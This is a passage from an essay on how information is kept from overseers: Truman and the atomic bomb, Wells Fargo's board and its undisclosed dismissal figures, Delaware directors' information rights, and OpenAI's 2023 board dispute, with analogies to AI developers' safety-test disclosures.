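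The meeting lasted 45 minutes at most. Groves recalled years later that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he didn't like to read papers, and that Stimson replied that they couldn't put it more concisely. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility :: Documents*, doubts that anybody could have absorbed so much in that time. Nobody was withholding much from Truman at this meeting, but he was overloaded and rushed because of what people had kept from him for the previous two years. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to subordinates.

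On 6 June Stimson told Truman that the Interim Committee, a group advising on atomic policy, had recommended that the Army use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, and keep it secret until then. The committee had decided that the target should be a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

### The Franck report and the Szilard petition

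Some of the scientists tried to reach senior officials themselves. Franck chaired a seven-member committee at the Chicago laboratory, which included Szilard and finished a report on 11 June 1945. The committee argued that a surprise attack on Japan would make other countries lose trust in the United States and would set off an arms race. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington the next day but did not get to see Stimson. Compton left it with Stimson's office, with a covering note pointing out that the committee had said little about the lives a quick end to the war might save.

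The Interim Committee's four scientific advisers, including Compton and Oppenheimer, did consider a demonstration of the bomb, and said on 16 June that they could propose none likely to end the war. It is unclear whether they had the whole Franck report. The report seems to have got no further than Stimson's staff, and there is no good evidence that Stimson read it or that Truman heard of it.

Szilard then wrote a petition to President Truman. In the final version, dated 17 July, 70 people at the Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had made its surrender terms public and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility. Szilard also wanted signatures from Los Alamos. Edward Teller, a physicist there, declined on 2 July and sent Oppenheimer a copy of his answer. Teller didn't think it was his place to object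 to how the military used the weapon. He felt entitled to work only for lifting the secrecy, so that the public could learn what a future war would mean.

Truman never saw the petition. Szilard gave it to Compton on 19 July, and Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, on 24 July. Nichols sent it to Groves the next day. Groves kept it until 1 August, then sent it to Stimson's office, where it was filed. Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, later explained in a note that the question of using the bomb was already settled, so forwarding the petition would have served no purpose. Truman was still on his way home from the Potsdam conference in Germany when the bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August.

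About two weeks of handling made the petition useless, though nobody refused to take it or destroyed it. The week Groves held it looks more deliberate than the rest of the delay. The petition might have made no difference, since Truman showed no inclination to change the plan. But it warned of the "sudden annihilation" of cities, which would have given a president who thought he was about to bomb a military base some reason to stop and ask about the target.

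### What Truman understood

Wellerstein's book *The Most Awful Responsibility*, published in December 2025, argues that Truman thought Hiroshima was a military base. Wellerstein's summary, *What You May Not Know About Truman*, says Truman more likely than not believed this until 8 August. He also had no warning of the attack on Nagasaki the next day.

The first claim depends on a conversation about Kyoto, Japan's old capital. Groves wanted the city to be the first target, and Stimson fought to protect it. Stimson last raised the matter with Truman on 24 July. According to Stimson's diary, they discussed strategy, and he said that destroying Kyoto might turn the Japanese towards Russia after the war. Truman's journal entry for the next day gives a different account. He wrote that he had told Stimson to make "military objectives and soldiers and sailors" the target and "not women and children",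 and that the target would be "a purely military one".

Wellerstein reads that entry as an honest record of a misunderstanding, though historians have often read it as Truman deceiving himself or posterity. He thinks Stimson, eager to save Kyoto, exaggerated how much it differed from Hiroshima, and that Truman believed he was choosing to bomb a base rather than a city. Other evidence gives this reading some support. Publishers Weekly's review of Wellerstein's book, *The Most Awful Responsibility*, mentions a sample announcement, shown to Truman, that named a "Nagasaki Naval Base" when Nagasaki wasn't on the list of targets. The historian Peter Kuznick recounts that Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, said angrily in 1949 that Truman had told him they would hit only military objectives.

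The evidence on the second bomb includes a telegram that Stimson showed Truman on 24 July. It gave the date for the first bomb "of tested type" as about 6 August and the second as about 24 August. The bomb tested in New Mexico on 16 July had used plutonium, and the telegram left out an untested uranium bomb that would be ready at nearly the same time as the first plutonium one. Someone who missed the words "of tested type" would have expected one bomb in early August and then a gap of more than two weeks, but the Army dropped two bombs in three days.

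The formal order for the attacks would have corrected this, since it told the Air Forces to drop more bombs as soon as they were ready. Stimson and Marshall approved it. Most historians assume Truman saw it too, but Wellerstein told Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that he has found no evidence of this from the time. He suspects historians have filled gaps in the record with whatever made sense in hindsight.

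Historians have good reasons to resist Wellerstein's interpretation. The record is incomplete, as he accepts, and people in the same building talk without taking notes. In *Countdown to Hiroshima*, Greg Mitchell (2021) asks of the same journal entry whether Truman knew the targets were city centres or "was lying to himself and history". Truman told journalists in December 1945 that he had made the decision himself and had weighed it "most prayerfully" with Stimson, so Wellerstein has to discount the president's own testimony. Truman had also received a 23-page memo that covered the plans for using the bomb, and he could have asked about them.

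In *Is the latest revisionist account right about Truman & Hiroshima?*, an essay on an earlier book, Michael Kort defends the traditional view that Truman knew the stakes. He cites proof that very high estimates of the casualties from invading Japan reached Truman. This answers the charge that Truman had no military reason to use the bomb, but it has little bearing on what Truman thought was at Hiroshima.

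Most reviewers have treated Wellerstein's book favorably. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* calls the argument about Truman's understanding the book's most original and most provocative part. The argument is still an inference from a handful of documents, and a single note of a conversation about Hiroshima could overturn it, but the journal and the telegram fit Wellerstein's account better than the usual one.

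Historians have agreed for decades that Truman decided far less than he later said. Groves described the president's role as "one of noninterference". According to Not Even Past, the closest Truman came to a written decision to use the first bomb was approving a press release. *Who Approved the Trinity Test* (Anders, 1988) reports that a government historian checked whether Roosevelt or Truman had approved the test in New Mexico, and found nothing in the published histories to suggest that the question had reached either of them. The choice of cities as targets may not have started at the top either. In *'The Rules of Civilized Warfare'*, Sean Malloy found that early discussions in Washington were about a military target, and the assumption that the bomb would fall on cities apparently arose at Los Alamos in 1943 and 1944.

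Truman stepped in on 10 August, the day after Nagasaki. Groves had just told Marshall in a memo that the next bomb was ahead of schedule and that the Army could use it within a week. Marshall wrote at the bottom that using it would need "express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told his cabinet he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop, because he couldn't bear the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people. He had had the power to give that order since April, but by August he also knew what the bombs did to a city and that another was coming.

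### Consent, war and later disclosure

The project's defenders can point out that elected leaders chose this secrecy. Roosevelt ordered it and decided when to brief Congress, Truman continued it, and the leaders of both parties in both chambers agreed to it. A legislature of 531 people can't keep a military secret, so it is reasonable for a few members to act for the rest. The country was also at war with governments that might have sped up their own work or attacked the plants if they had learned of the project. The secret did hold against those governments. The Military Policy Committee reported in early 1944 that it had found no Axis espionage against the project, and investigators found none later in the war.

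The government also told the public a great deal about the project after the bombings. On 12 August 1945 it released the Smyth Report, a technical and administrative history of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Groves, Stimson and Conant had debated the release with reluctant British officials ten days earlier, and Truman made the final decision. In 1946 Congress passed a law that moved the programme from the Army to a civilian commission. The law also set up a joint committee of Congress and required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", an arrangement similar to what Engel had sought throughout the war.

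These points are strong for the years when Germany might have been building a bomb, but weaker for the summer of 1945. Germany had surrendered in May, and the open questions were whether, where and how often to use the weapon on Japan, which had no comparable programme. Surprise still mattered to the Army, but the Army could have kept it even if a few more legislators had known about the choice. The Smyth Report came out too late for anyone to act on what it revealed before the bomb was first used. Roosevelt's consent to the arrangement didn't help Truman much either, because Roosevelt died without passing on his understanding of it.

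Steven Aftergood (2014) writes that the Manhattan Project, with its hidden budget and minimal notice to Congress, became the model for secret government programmes in the Cold War and after.

### The spies who got in

Soviet agents learned far more about the bomb than almost anyone in Congress did. By early 1943, people at the Berkeley laboratory were passing information to the Soviet vice-consul in San Francisco. A Soviet engineer working as a spy had contacts in the Chicago laboratory by early 1944 and collected a lot of technical material before the FBI found out. The worst leaks were at Los Alamos, where Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team, and David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, gave away details of the bomb itself. The project's counterintelligence officers didn't learn about the spying there until late summer 1945, after the war ended.

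Groves's rules probably still limited what each spy could collect, and without them Germany might have learned about the project more easily. The secret might also have leaked if more members of Congress had known it. Security officers opened more than 1,500 leak investigations during the project, and most of the leaks they traced came from carelessness.

But need-to-know rules are a poor defence against a spy whose job requires access to the secrets. The rules gave Fuchs access because he worked on the bomb, but not Engel, who only had to vote on it. Fuchs passed on knowledge of how to build the weapon, whereas Engel wanted to know what the project was for and whether the money was well spent. Truman, as president, needed to know what stood at the aiming point and how soon the next bomb would be ready. The information Engel and Truman needed would not have helped the Soviet Union much in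 building its own bomb.

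## Wells Fargo's board, and what company law says directors must be told

Congressman Engel had to vote on a project whose purpose the Army wouldn't explain. The directors of Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, were much better placed in 2015. They knew what their bank did and had a risk committee, but they didn't get the number that committee needed, even though it had asked for it.

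Carrie Tolstedt ran the Community Bank, Wells Fargo's retail division, from 2007. Its branch staff had sales targets for checking accounts, credit cards and other products, and many feared losing their jobs if they missed them. Some met the targets by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. They forged signatures and moved customers' money into the new accounts to make them look used. Wells Fargo later admitted that its staff had opened millions of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts and other products between 2002 and 2016.

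Most of what outsiders know about the board's side of this comes from Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). Four independent directors oversaw the investigation, and a law firm, Shearman & Sterling, interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents. But the report was the board's account of itself, and *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) called this kind of in-house inquiry only nominally independent. It noted that the report came out two weeks before the annual meeting, and that an adviser to shareholders had recommended voting against all four directors. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, on her lawyers' advice, so her side is mostly missing.

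### What the Community Bank reported upward

Before 2014 the board heard almost nothing about sales misconduct. Senior managers sent it a quarterly list of the largest risks facing the bank. The February 2013 list included 17 large risks and four emerging ones, but not sales misconduct. Quarterly reports to the board's audit committee had mentioned sales "gaming" since at least 2002, but they were 50 to 150 pages long and grouped it with matters such as embezzlement and expense fraud.

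Managers twice warned the board that the sales practices were a high risk, both times after an outsider had acted. The first warning came two months after the *Los Angeles Times* published an article about the practices in December 2013. Over the next year the directors heard repeatedly that things were improving, and in February 2015 managers lowered the risk to medium. They raised it back to high after the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank on 4 May 2015.

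Tolstedt tightly controlled what information left her division. When she learned that a regional head, Lisa Stevens, had discussed sales pressure with the bank's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, she told Stevens to stop speaking to him. Loughlin depended on the division's own risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, who reported directly to Tolstedt. In 2012 Russ Anderson complained to the head of corporate security that his reporting made the problem sound "so much worse than it is". Later, when risk staff thought a presentation to senior managers should describe the current state of the problem, Russ Anderson wrote that she would rather cover that part orally, because regulators would see the slides.

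### 230 dismissals or 2,522

After the Los Angeles lawsuit, Enrique Hernandez, who chaired the board's Risk Committee, asked for a presentation on the case and on sales practices more broadly. John Stumpf, the chief executive and board chairman, read a draft and told its writers that the committee would want to know how many employees the bank had dismissed for sales violations, and what share of the workforce they were.

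The next draft disclosed that the bank had dismissed about 1% of the division's regional employees for such violations in 2013 and 2014. A lawyer questioned the basis for the figure, and the group deleted it during a conference call. The participants whom investigators interviewed all said they couldn't remember why. From the emails, the investigators concluded that Russ Anderson had most likely argued that the figure was unreliable, with Tolstedt backing her. The head of Internal Investigations, who had counted 1,229 dismissals and resignations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014, had already defended the data.

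On 19 May 2015 the Risk Committee heard that the bank had dismissed 230 people. That number came from a single investigation, which began in Southern California and then expanded to retail branches elsewhere. To find suspects, the division had looked for employees who changed customers' phone numbers at least 50 times in three months, usually to keep the bank's quality surveys from reaching those customers. Even 230 shocked the committee, and a participant wrote at the time that the committee felt blindsided.

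The figure was a clear example of selective briefing. It seems to have been an accurate count for one investigation, but the committee had asked for the total across the whole division, which was 2,522 for the same two years, or 11 times as many. Several directors left the meeting thinking the bank had dismissed 200 to 300 people, mostly in Southern California.

| When | Who heard | Figure | What it counted |
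|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2013 | Stumpf | About 1,000 a year | Dismissals for sales violations |
| May 2015 | Risk Committee | 230 | Dismissals from one investigation, 2013 and 2014 |
| May 2016 | Audit committee | 1,327 and 960 | Dismissals and resignations in 2014 and in 2015 |
| July 2016 | Audit committee | 483 | The first five months of 2016 |
| September 2016 | The full board and the public | About 5,300 | Dismissals from January 2011 to 7 March 2016 |

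Comparing 230 directly with 5,300 exaggerates the gap, because the larger figure covers just over five years. The two counts for 2014 (1,293 and 1,327) come from different internal reports and don't quite match.

The directors wrote that they learned of the 5,300 dismissals only when the bank settled with its regulators and the City Attorney in September 2016. This slightly understates what the board knew. By May 2016 its audit committee had figures for two years that added up to 2,287. The audit committee's chair also sat on the Risk Committee, which consisted of the chairs of the other committees, so at least one director was well placed to compare that total with the figure of 230. Stumpf, the chairman, had known the rough annual figure since late 2013.

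The missing number affected at least one decision. In February 2016 a board committee set senior executives' pay for 2015. Several directors wanted to treat Tolstedt differently from her colleagues, but Stumpf argued against it and they gave way. They still believed the problem was mostly in Southern California and involved about 230 people.

### Concealment and complacency

The investigators found that Tolstedt and Russ Anderson had worked to keep the dismissal figures from the board. Deleting a figure that a board committee has asked for is unlikely to be an accident. The investigators thought the two probably wanted freedom to fix the problem in their own way, rather than to encourage the misconduct.

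But other people who had the figure didn't find it alarming. Stumpf reacted well to the 1% because he took it to mean that 99% of employees were doing their jobs properly. The bank's chief operational risk officer knew of about 1,000 dismissals a year and considered the number low and stable. The human resources department had plenty of information about individual cases but no way to combine it. Even if Tolstedt had been completely open, the board might well have received the number late, along with an assurance that it was normal.

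Russ Anderson still defends that view. In American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, she said that 5,300 dismissals in a network of 6,000 branches was less than one per branch per year. Her arithmetic is right, at about one for every six branches each year, but she is counting only the people the bank caught. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Carrie L. Tolstedt* (2023), in July 2014 the division's monitoring team investigated only the most extreme 0.01% to 0.05% of employees whose activity raised a red flag.

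### What the directors could have asked

The Risk Committee had already made the obvious request. When it was given the figure of 230, a director could have asked whether that included everyone the bank had dismissed for sales violations in 2013 and 2014. The best person to ask was the head of Internal Investigations, who had the total ready and didn't work for Tolstedt.

A second useful question was how many employees the monitoring team had flagged and how many of those it had investigated. A screening process that lets nearly everyone through has the same flaw as the weak safety test described earlier.

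The directors could also have asked for a measure that didn't depend on catching staff breaking the rules. The division tracked the share of new accounts in which customers deposited more than a trivial sum. That share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, a sign that staff were selling many accounts that customers didn't want.

The directors accepted in their report that they should have demanded detailed plans and ways of measuring progress. They also said they should have pushed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt by October 2015, when many of them thought she was playing down the problem. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, thought the directors had still failed to deal properly with the board's own role.

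Tougher questioning alone might not have worked. Hernandez was highly critical of Tolstedt in May, yet in October she gave the full board another presentation that he believed minimised the issue. That fits Adams and Ferreira's argument that stricter boards may be told less, although Tolstedt had been holding back bad news for years before any director was strict with her. The bank's most promising change came in 2016, when it moved 4,100 risk employees out of the business divisions and into the central risk department, so that they no longer worked for the people whose risks they assessed.

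### The penalties

The board dismissed five senior executives of the Community Bank for cause and cancelled or took back more than $180 million in pay from senior leaders. Tolstedt lost about $66 million in shares and options, and Stumpf about $69 million. The bank paid $190 million in penalties in 2016 and another $3 billion in 2020.

Tolstedt was the only executive to face criminal charges. In March 2023 she agreed to plead guilty to obstructing a bank examination. Her offence concerned the memo she had helped to prepare for the Risk Committee's meeting in May 2015. She knew that the memo would also go to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency whose examiners supervise national banks, and she admitted that she had tried to use it to play down the problem. The memo left out how many people had been dismissed or had resigned under investigation, and what a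 tiny share of suspicious activity the division investigated.

The crime, then, was obstructing the regulator. The board was the memo's intended reader, but the charge did not depend on what the directors were led to believe. The same law wouldn't cover an executive at an AI developer who cut a test result from a briefing, because it protects only examinations of financial institutions. (Anthropic has likened some of its outside evaluators to bank examiners, but they don't have this law behind them.)

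The plea agreement allowed for up to 16 months in prison. According to ABI's *Former Wells Fargo Executive Avoids Prison in Fake-Accounts Scandal*, Judge Josephine Staton sentenced Tolstedt in September 2023 to three years' probation, including six months' home confinement, plus a $100,000 fine and 120 hours of community service. Banking Dive reports that the judge said holding more people accountable would be a better deterrent. Tolstedt also accepted a ban from banking and a $17 million penalty from the OCC. She settled separately with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), without admitting or denying its allegations that she had misled investors. The SEC's *Former Wells Fargo Senior Executive Carrie Tolstedt Agrees to Settle* (2023) lists a $3 million penalty, about $1.9 million in repaid gains and interest, and a permanent ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company.

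Stumpf paid $17.5 million to the OCC and $2.5 million to the SEC. Most of the penalties against people below him were later reduced. In January 2025 the OCC (2025) announced a decision that Russ Anderson had failed to escalate obvious risks and had given its examiners false or incomplete information. It ordered her to pay $10 million, but settled later that year without any payment. She has always denied the allegations. Two former audit executives, who faced penalties of $8.5 million between them, settled for $150,000. A retired judge who had heard the cases speculated that the agency no longer expected the appeal courts to support it.

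### A director's right to see the records

Wells Fargo is incorporated in Delaware, like most large US companies, so Delaware law sets the duties of its directors and officers. Anthropic and the company through which OpenAI does business are Delaware corporations too.

Under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, any director may examine the company's books and "other corporate records" for a purpose reasonably related to the director's job. If the company refuses, it must prove that the director's purpose is improper, according to the text reproduced by CounselStack. A judge can, without a full trial, order the company to open the records.

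Jason Kalisman, a director of the hotel company Morgans, had to fight for this right in 2013. He belonged to a committee considering the company's future, and his investment firm had just announced a rival slate of candidates for the board. When he asked what was going on, he was told that nothing was being planned. On 29 March he received notice of a board meeting the next day to approve a large deal with a fellow director's investment firm. He received more than 450 pages of documents that day. The other directors approved the deal over his objections.

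Kalisman sued and asked for the legal advice behind the deal. In *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al* (Laster, 2013), Travis Laster, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, largely sided with him. Laster called a director's right to information "essentially unfettered" and ruled that a company cannot choose which directors get what information. The other directors argued that Kalisman would use the material to harm the company. Laster answered that a fear of misuse was not enough to withhold it, since the company could sue Kalisman if he misused it. Concrete evidence might have changed the result. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not refuse to show a director its test logs merely because she might leak them, but a judge could set conditions on how she sees them.

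Laster listed three situations in which a board can keep legally privileged material from a director. The director may have agreed to it in advance. The board may openly form a committee without him, which can keep its own lawyers' advice to itself. Or he and the company may have become so clearly opposed that he can no longer regard the company's lawyers as his own. A hostile majority can use the second to shut out a critic, at least from legal advice, but it must do so openly.

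Disputes like this seldom reach court. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information*, a law firm's note on a 2016 case, attributes this to the strength of the right and advises directors to ask for what they need instead of "all communications". In a 2019 case about the founder of the pizza company Papa John's, the court also ordered directors to hand over relevant messages from their personal email accounts and phones, Fox Rothschild reports.

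Hernandez had all of these rights in May 2015. He could have used them to get the total if he had known that 230 was only part of it.

### The duty to have a reporting system

Delaware courts also require directors to make some effort to be informed. The rule comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million to settle claims that it illegally paid doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors, saying they should have known. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement of the suit and wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reasonable system for getting information to them. He also wrote that a claim that directors had failed to do this was "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

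Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the rule in 2006, holding that directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Either way, shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, meaning that they knew they weren't doing their job and weren't just careless.

For two decades few such claims got far, until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died in the 2015 outbreak. Shareholders alleged that managers had received a series of bad hygiene reports, but that the board's minutes showed no sign of them. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers must report problems. Blue Bell replied that it had followed government food rules and that its managers discussed operations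 with the board. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and following government rules did not amount to a system for informing the board.

The Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The complaint alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, that managers raised the subject with directors only when they chose to, and that the directors accepted assurances after the first crash that the aircraft was safe. The court let the claims against the directors proceed, and the case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

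Both rulings came before any trial, so no court found that the directors had broken their duty. The rulings still gave other boards a strong reason to make safety a regular agenda item.

Wells Fargo shows how little the rule requires beyond that. The bank had a risk committee, quarterly risk reports and an ethics hotline, so its directors did have a system for monitoring risk. Shareholders sued them over how they handled the warnings they received. A federal judge in California let most of the case continue in 2017, and insurers eventually paid $240 million to settle it. A director who can show that managers misled her has a good defence to such a claim. That is fair to her, but the law then does little to make the next briefing more complete.

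### Officers who keep things from the board

It was less clear that executives had a similar duty until January 2023, when Laster ruled that they do, in a case about David Fairhurst, the former head of human resources at McDonald's. Shareholders alleged that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and harassed employees himself. Laster reasoned that a board can't watch over a company unless its officers gather information and pass it up. An officer must therefore make a good-faith effort to do so, and deal with serious warning signs or report them upward. For most officers the duty covers their own department, while a chief executive's covers the whole company.

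The duty closely fits Tolstedt's and Russ Anderson's position, but it is hard to enforce. Shareholders must again show bad faith, and the claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors a few weeks after his January ruling. The case against Fairhurst then ended as well, because the shareholders hadn't shown that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue him. The duty also binds only officers, and the engineer who runs a dangerous-capability test at an AI developer would often not be one.

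An executive who hides his own interest in a decision runs a larger legal risk. John Haley, chairman and chief executive of the consulting company Towers Watson, led its merger negotiations with Willis, an insurance broker. According to Potter Anderson's *City of Fort Myers General Employees’ Pension Fund v. Haley*, shareholders alleged that he didn't tell his board about a pay proposal from a large Willis shareholder. The proposal could have raised his pay fivefold in the merged company. The shareholders who sued argued that he had accepted a worse deal for Towers as a result.

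A lower court dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court revived it in 2020 by four votes to one. The majority thought a reasonable director would have wanted to know about the proposal when judging the deal. The dissenting judge thought the details added nothing important because the board already knew Haley would probably get a raise in a bigger company (Sherry, 2020, *CEO sold out shareholders for higher post-merger comp, plaintiffs alleged*). The judges disagreed about whether a board that knows something in outline has been told enough. An AI developer's directors could have the same argument with executives who told them that a model did "well" on a hacking test, but not that it found new flaws by itself.

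The ruling decided only whether the case could continue, not whether Haley did anything wrong. Courts have also said much less about what directors must disclose to each other than about what they must tell shareholders, according to lawyers at Morris James. Haley allegedly hid a personal stake in a merger. An AI executive whose shares would rise sharply after a launch, and who kept a bad safety result from the board before the vote, might face a similar claim. But a court would have to extend the reasoning from a hidden conflict of interest to a hidden test result, and it might refuse.

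### What this means for AI developers

Under Delaware's rules, a suspicious director of an AI developer could demand the list of tests on an unreleased model and the raw results, and a judge could order the company to produce them within weeks. None of the other rules works that fast. Shareholders sued over Blue Bell and Boeing after people had died, and over Wells Fargo after years of misconduct. A payment from insurers long afterwards would not help anyone harmed by a model that the board would have stopped.

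Shareholders have also lost some of their ability to find out what happened. Faegre Drinker explains that Delaware narrowed their inspection rights in March 2025 because companies complained that requests had become too burdensome. Shareholders are now mostly limited to minutes, papers that went to the board and other formal records. To get more, a shareholder must show a compelling need and bring clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential. Board papers can still prove that directors never discussed a danger, but they are much less likely to show that an executive knew about it and left it out.

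Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a kind of for-profit company that Delaware created in 2013, and so is OpenAI's operating company. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation. The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. A board that learns of a dangerous result can therefore delay a profitable launch with less fear of its shareholders. But the law gives its directors no extra right to be told about the result. The rules on inspection, reporting systems and officers' duties are the same as for an ordinary corporation.

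A court might well treat safety as mission critical for a developer whose charter is about making AI benefit humanity. But members of the public couldn't bring the case, and shareholders can sue over the balancing duty only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

The people with the clearest safety role may not be directors of the company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a committee of its nonprofit's board, and the nonprofit is a separate corporation. The committee's chair can attend the operating company's board meetings as an observer and see the safety information its directors receive, but this access depends on commitments OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general in 2025 rather than on section 220.

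Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints directors, but its trustees are not directors. Laster wrote in the Morgans case that a shareholder is generally entitled to see what its representative on the board sees. The Trust holds a special class of shares, so it might be able to use that rule, but only if a court accepted that the directors it appoints represent it.

The right to inspect records also ends when a director leaves the board, as the Court of Chancery held in a 2012 case that Morris James summarises. A director who resigns in protest over a missing test result can no longer use section 220 to find it.

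## OpenAI in 2023: what the board said it was not told

Wells Fargo's directors did not change Carrie Tolstedt's pay for 2015, partly because they had asked for the number of dismissals and nobody had given it to them. By contrast, four of OpenAI's directors decided in November 2023 that they had learned enough about their chief executive, Sam Altman, to dismiss him, but he was back in the job within five days.

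OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a company that could take investors' money. In 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled that company and could dismiss its chief executive. The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission of making AI benefit humanity, not to the investors. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who interviewed more than a hundred people for a *New Yorker* investigation (April 2026), describe this as a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success, or even its survival.

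By then the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the board's chairman and OpenAI's president) and Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI's chief scientist) worked at the company. Adam D'Angelo (who ran Quora), Helen Toner (an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University) and Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur) were independent. On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work, but they gave no examples.

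The examples came out over the next two and a half years. Toner gave some on a podcast in May 2024, and Farrow and Marantz published more. Others came from sworn testimony in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

### What the directors complained of

Two further witnesses are Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, and Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023. Several of the complaints concern the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body whose job was to review risky new models before release.

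| Subject | Who says so | Answer from Altman or OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The launch of ChatGPT | Toner and Zilis, under oath | Altman disputes Toner's recollection |
| Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund | Toner, in a podcast | A temporary arrangement that earned him nothing |
| Safety approval for GPT-4 features | Farrow and Marantz, from interviews and internal messages | No specific reply in their article |
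| Microsoft's early release in India | Toner, under oath; Farrow and Marantz | No specific reply in their article |
| Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review | Murati and Toner, under oath | "Not a big deal", according to an OpenAI representative |
| What one director thought of another | McCauley, under oath; Toner, in a podcast | Only a general one: Altman testified that he believes he is honest |

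OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in the podcast, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She repeated the claim in a video deposition that Musk's lawyers played at the trial. According to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) in The Verge, she had seen screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. She concluded that Altman was not very interested in helping the directors oversee him. Zilis testified that the entire board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had launched something so big without telling them. However, Zilis has ties to Musk's side of the lawsuit. She works for his company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman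 sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Altman said in 2024 that he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection. He described ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, built on a model that OpenAI had already offered to customers for months, and said he had discussed the wider release plan with the board. If he is right, nobody hid the launch, and the executives misjudged what the directors would want to hear about. This episode is the most likely of them all to be innocent, since hardly anyone at OpenAI expected the chatbot to become so popular.

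In the same podcast, Toner said Altman hadn't told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI replied that the ownership was a temporary legal arrangement and that he had no financial stake in the fund. It took the fund out of his name in the spring of 2024. The other directors needed to know about the arrangement to judge his independence, even if it earned him nothing. Altman did disclose other interests. Zilis disliked a proposed deal with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had both invested, but confirmed that the two men had told the board about their stakes and had not voted on the deal.

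The complaint about GPT-4 goes back to a board meeting in December 2022. Farrow and Marantz report that Altman assured the directors that a safety panel had approved various features of the model, which OpenAI had not yet released. Toner asked for the documents, which showed that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features, one that let users adapt the model to specific tasks and another that deployed it as a personal assistant. Altman may have misunderstood the panel's decision. Either way, Toner caught the error only because she asked for the documents, which no Wells Fargo director did when the Risk Committee heard the figure of 230.

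As McCauley was leaving that same meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of an OpenAI model there before the required safety review was complete, and Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefing. Farrow and Marantz call the product an early version of ChatGPT, while TechCrunch, in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, calls it GPT-4. Toner testified that Microsoft had released a version without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. The lapse was Microsoft's, so the complaint against Altman is only that he kept quiet about it. The omission was still serious because Microsoft was half of the joint safety board, and the directors could hardly judge whether the arrangement worked without knowing that one partner had ignored it.

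The Indian release and the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, which press reports sometimes confuse, happened about a year apart and involved different models. In 2023, as OpenAI prepared to release Turbo, Altman told Murati that the legal department had decided the model didn't need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, he wrote back that he was "confused where sam got that impression", according to Farrow and Marantz. When a lawyer asked Murati in her deposition whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

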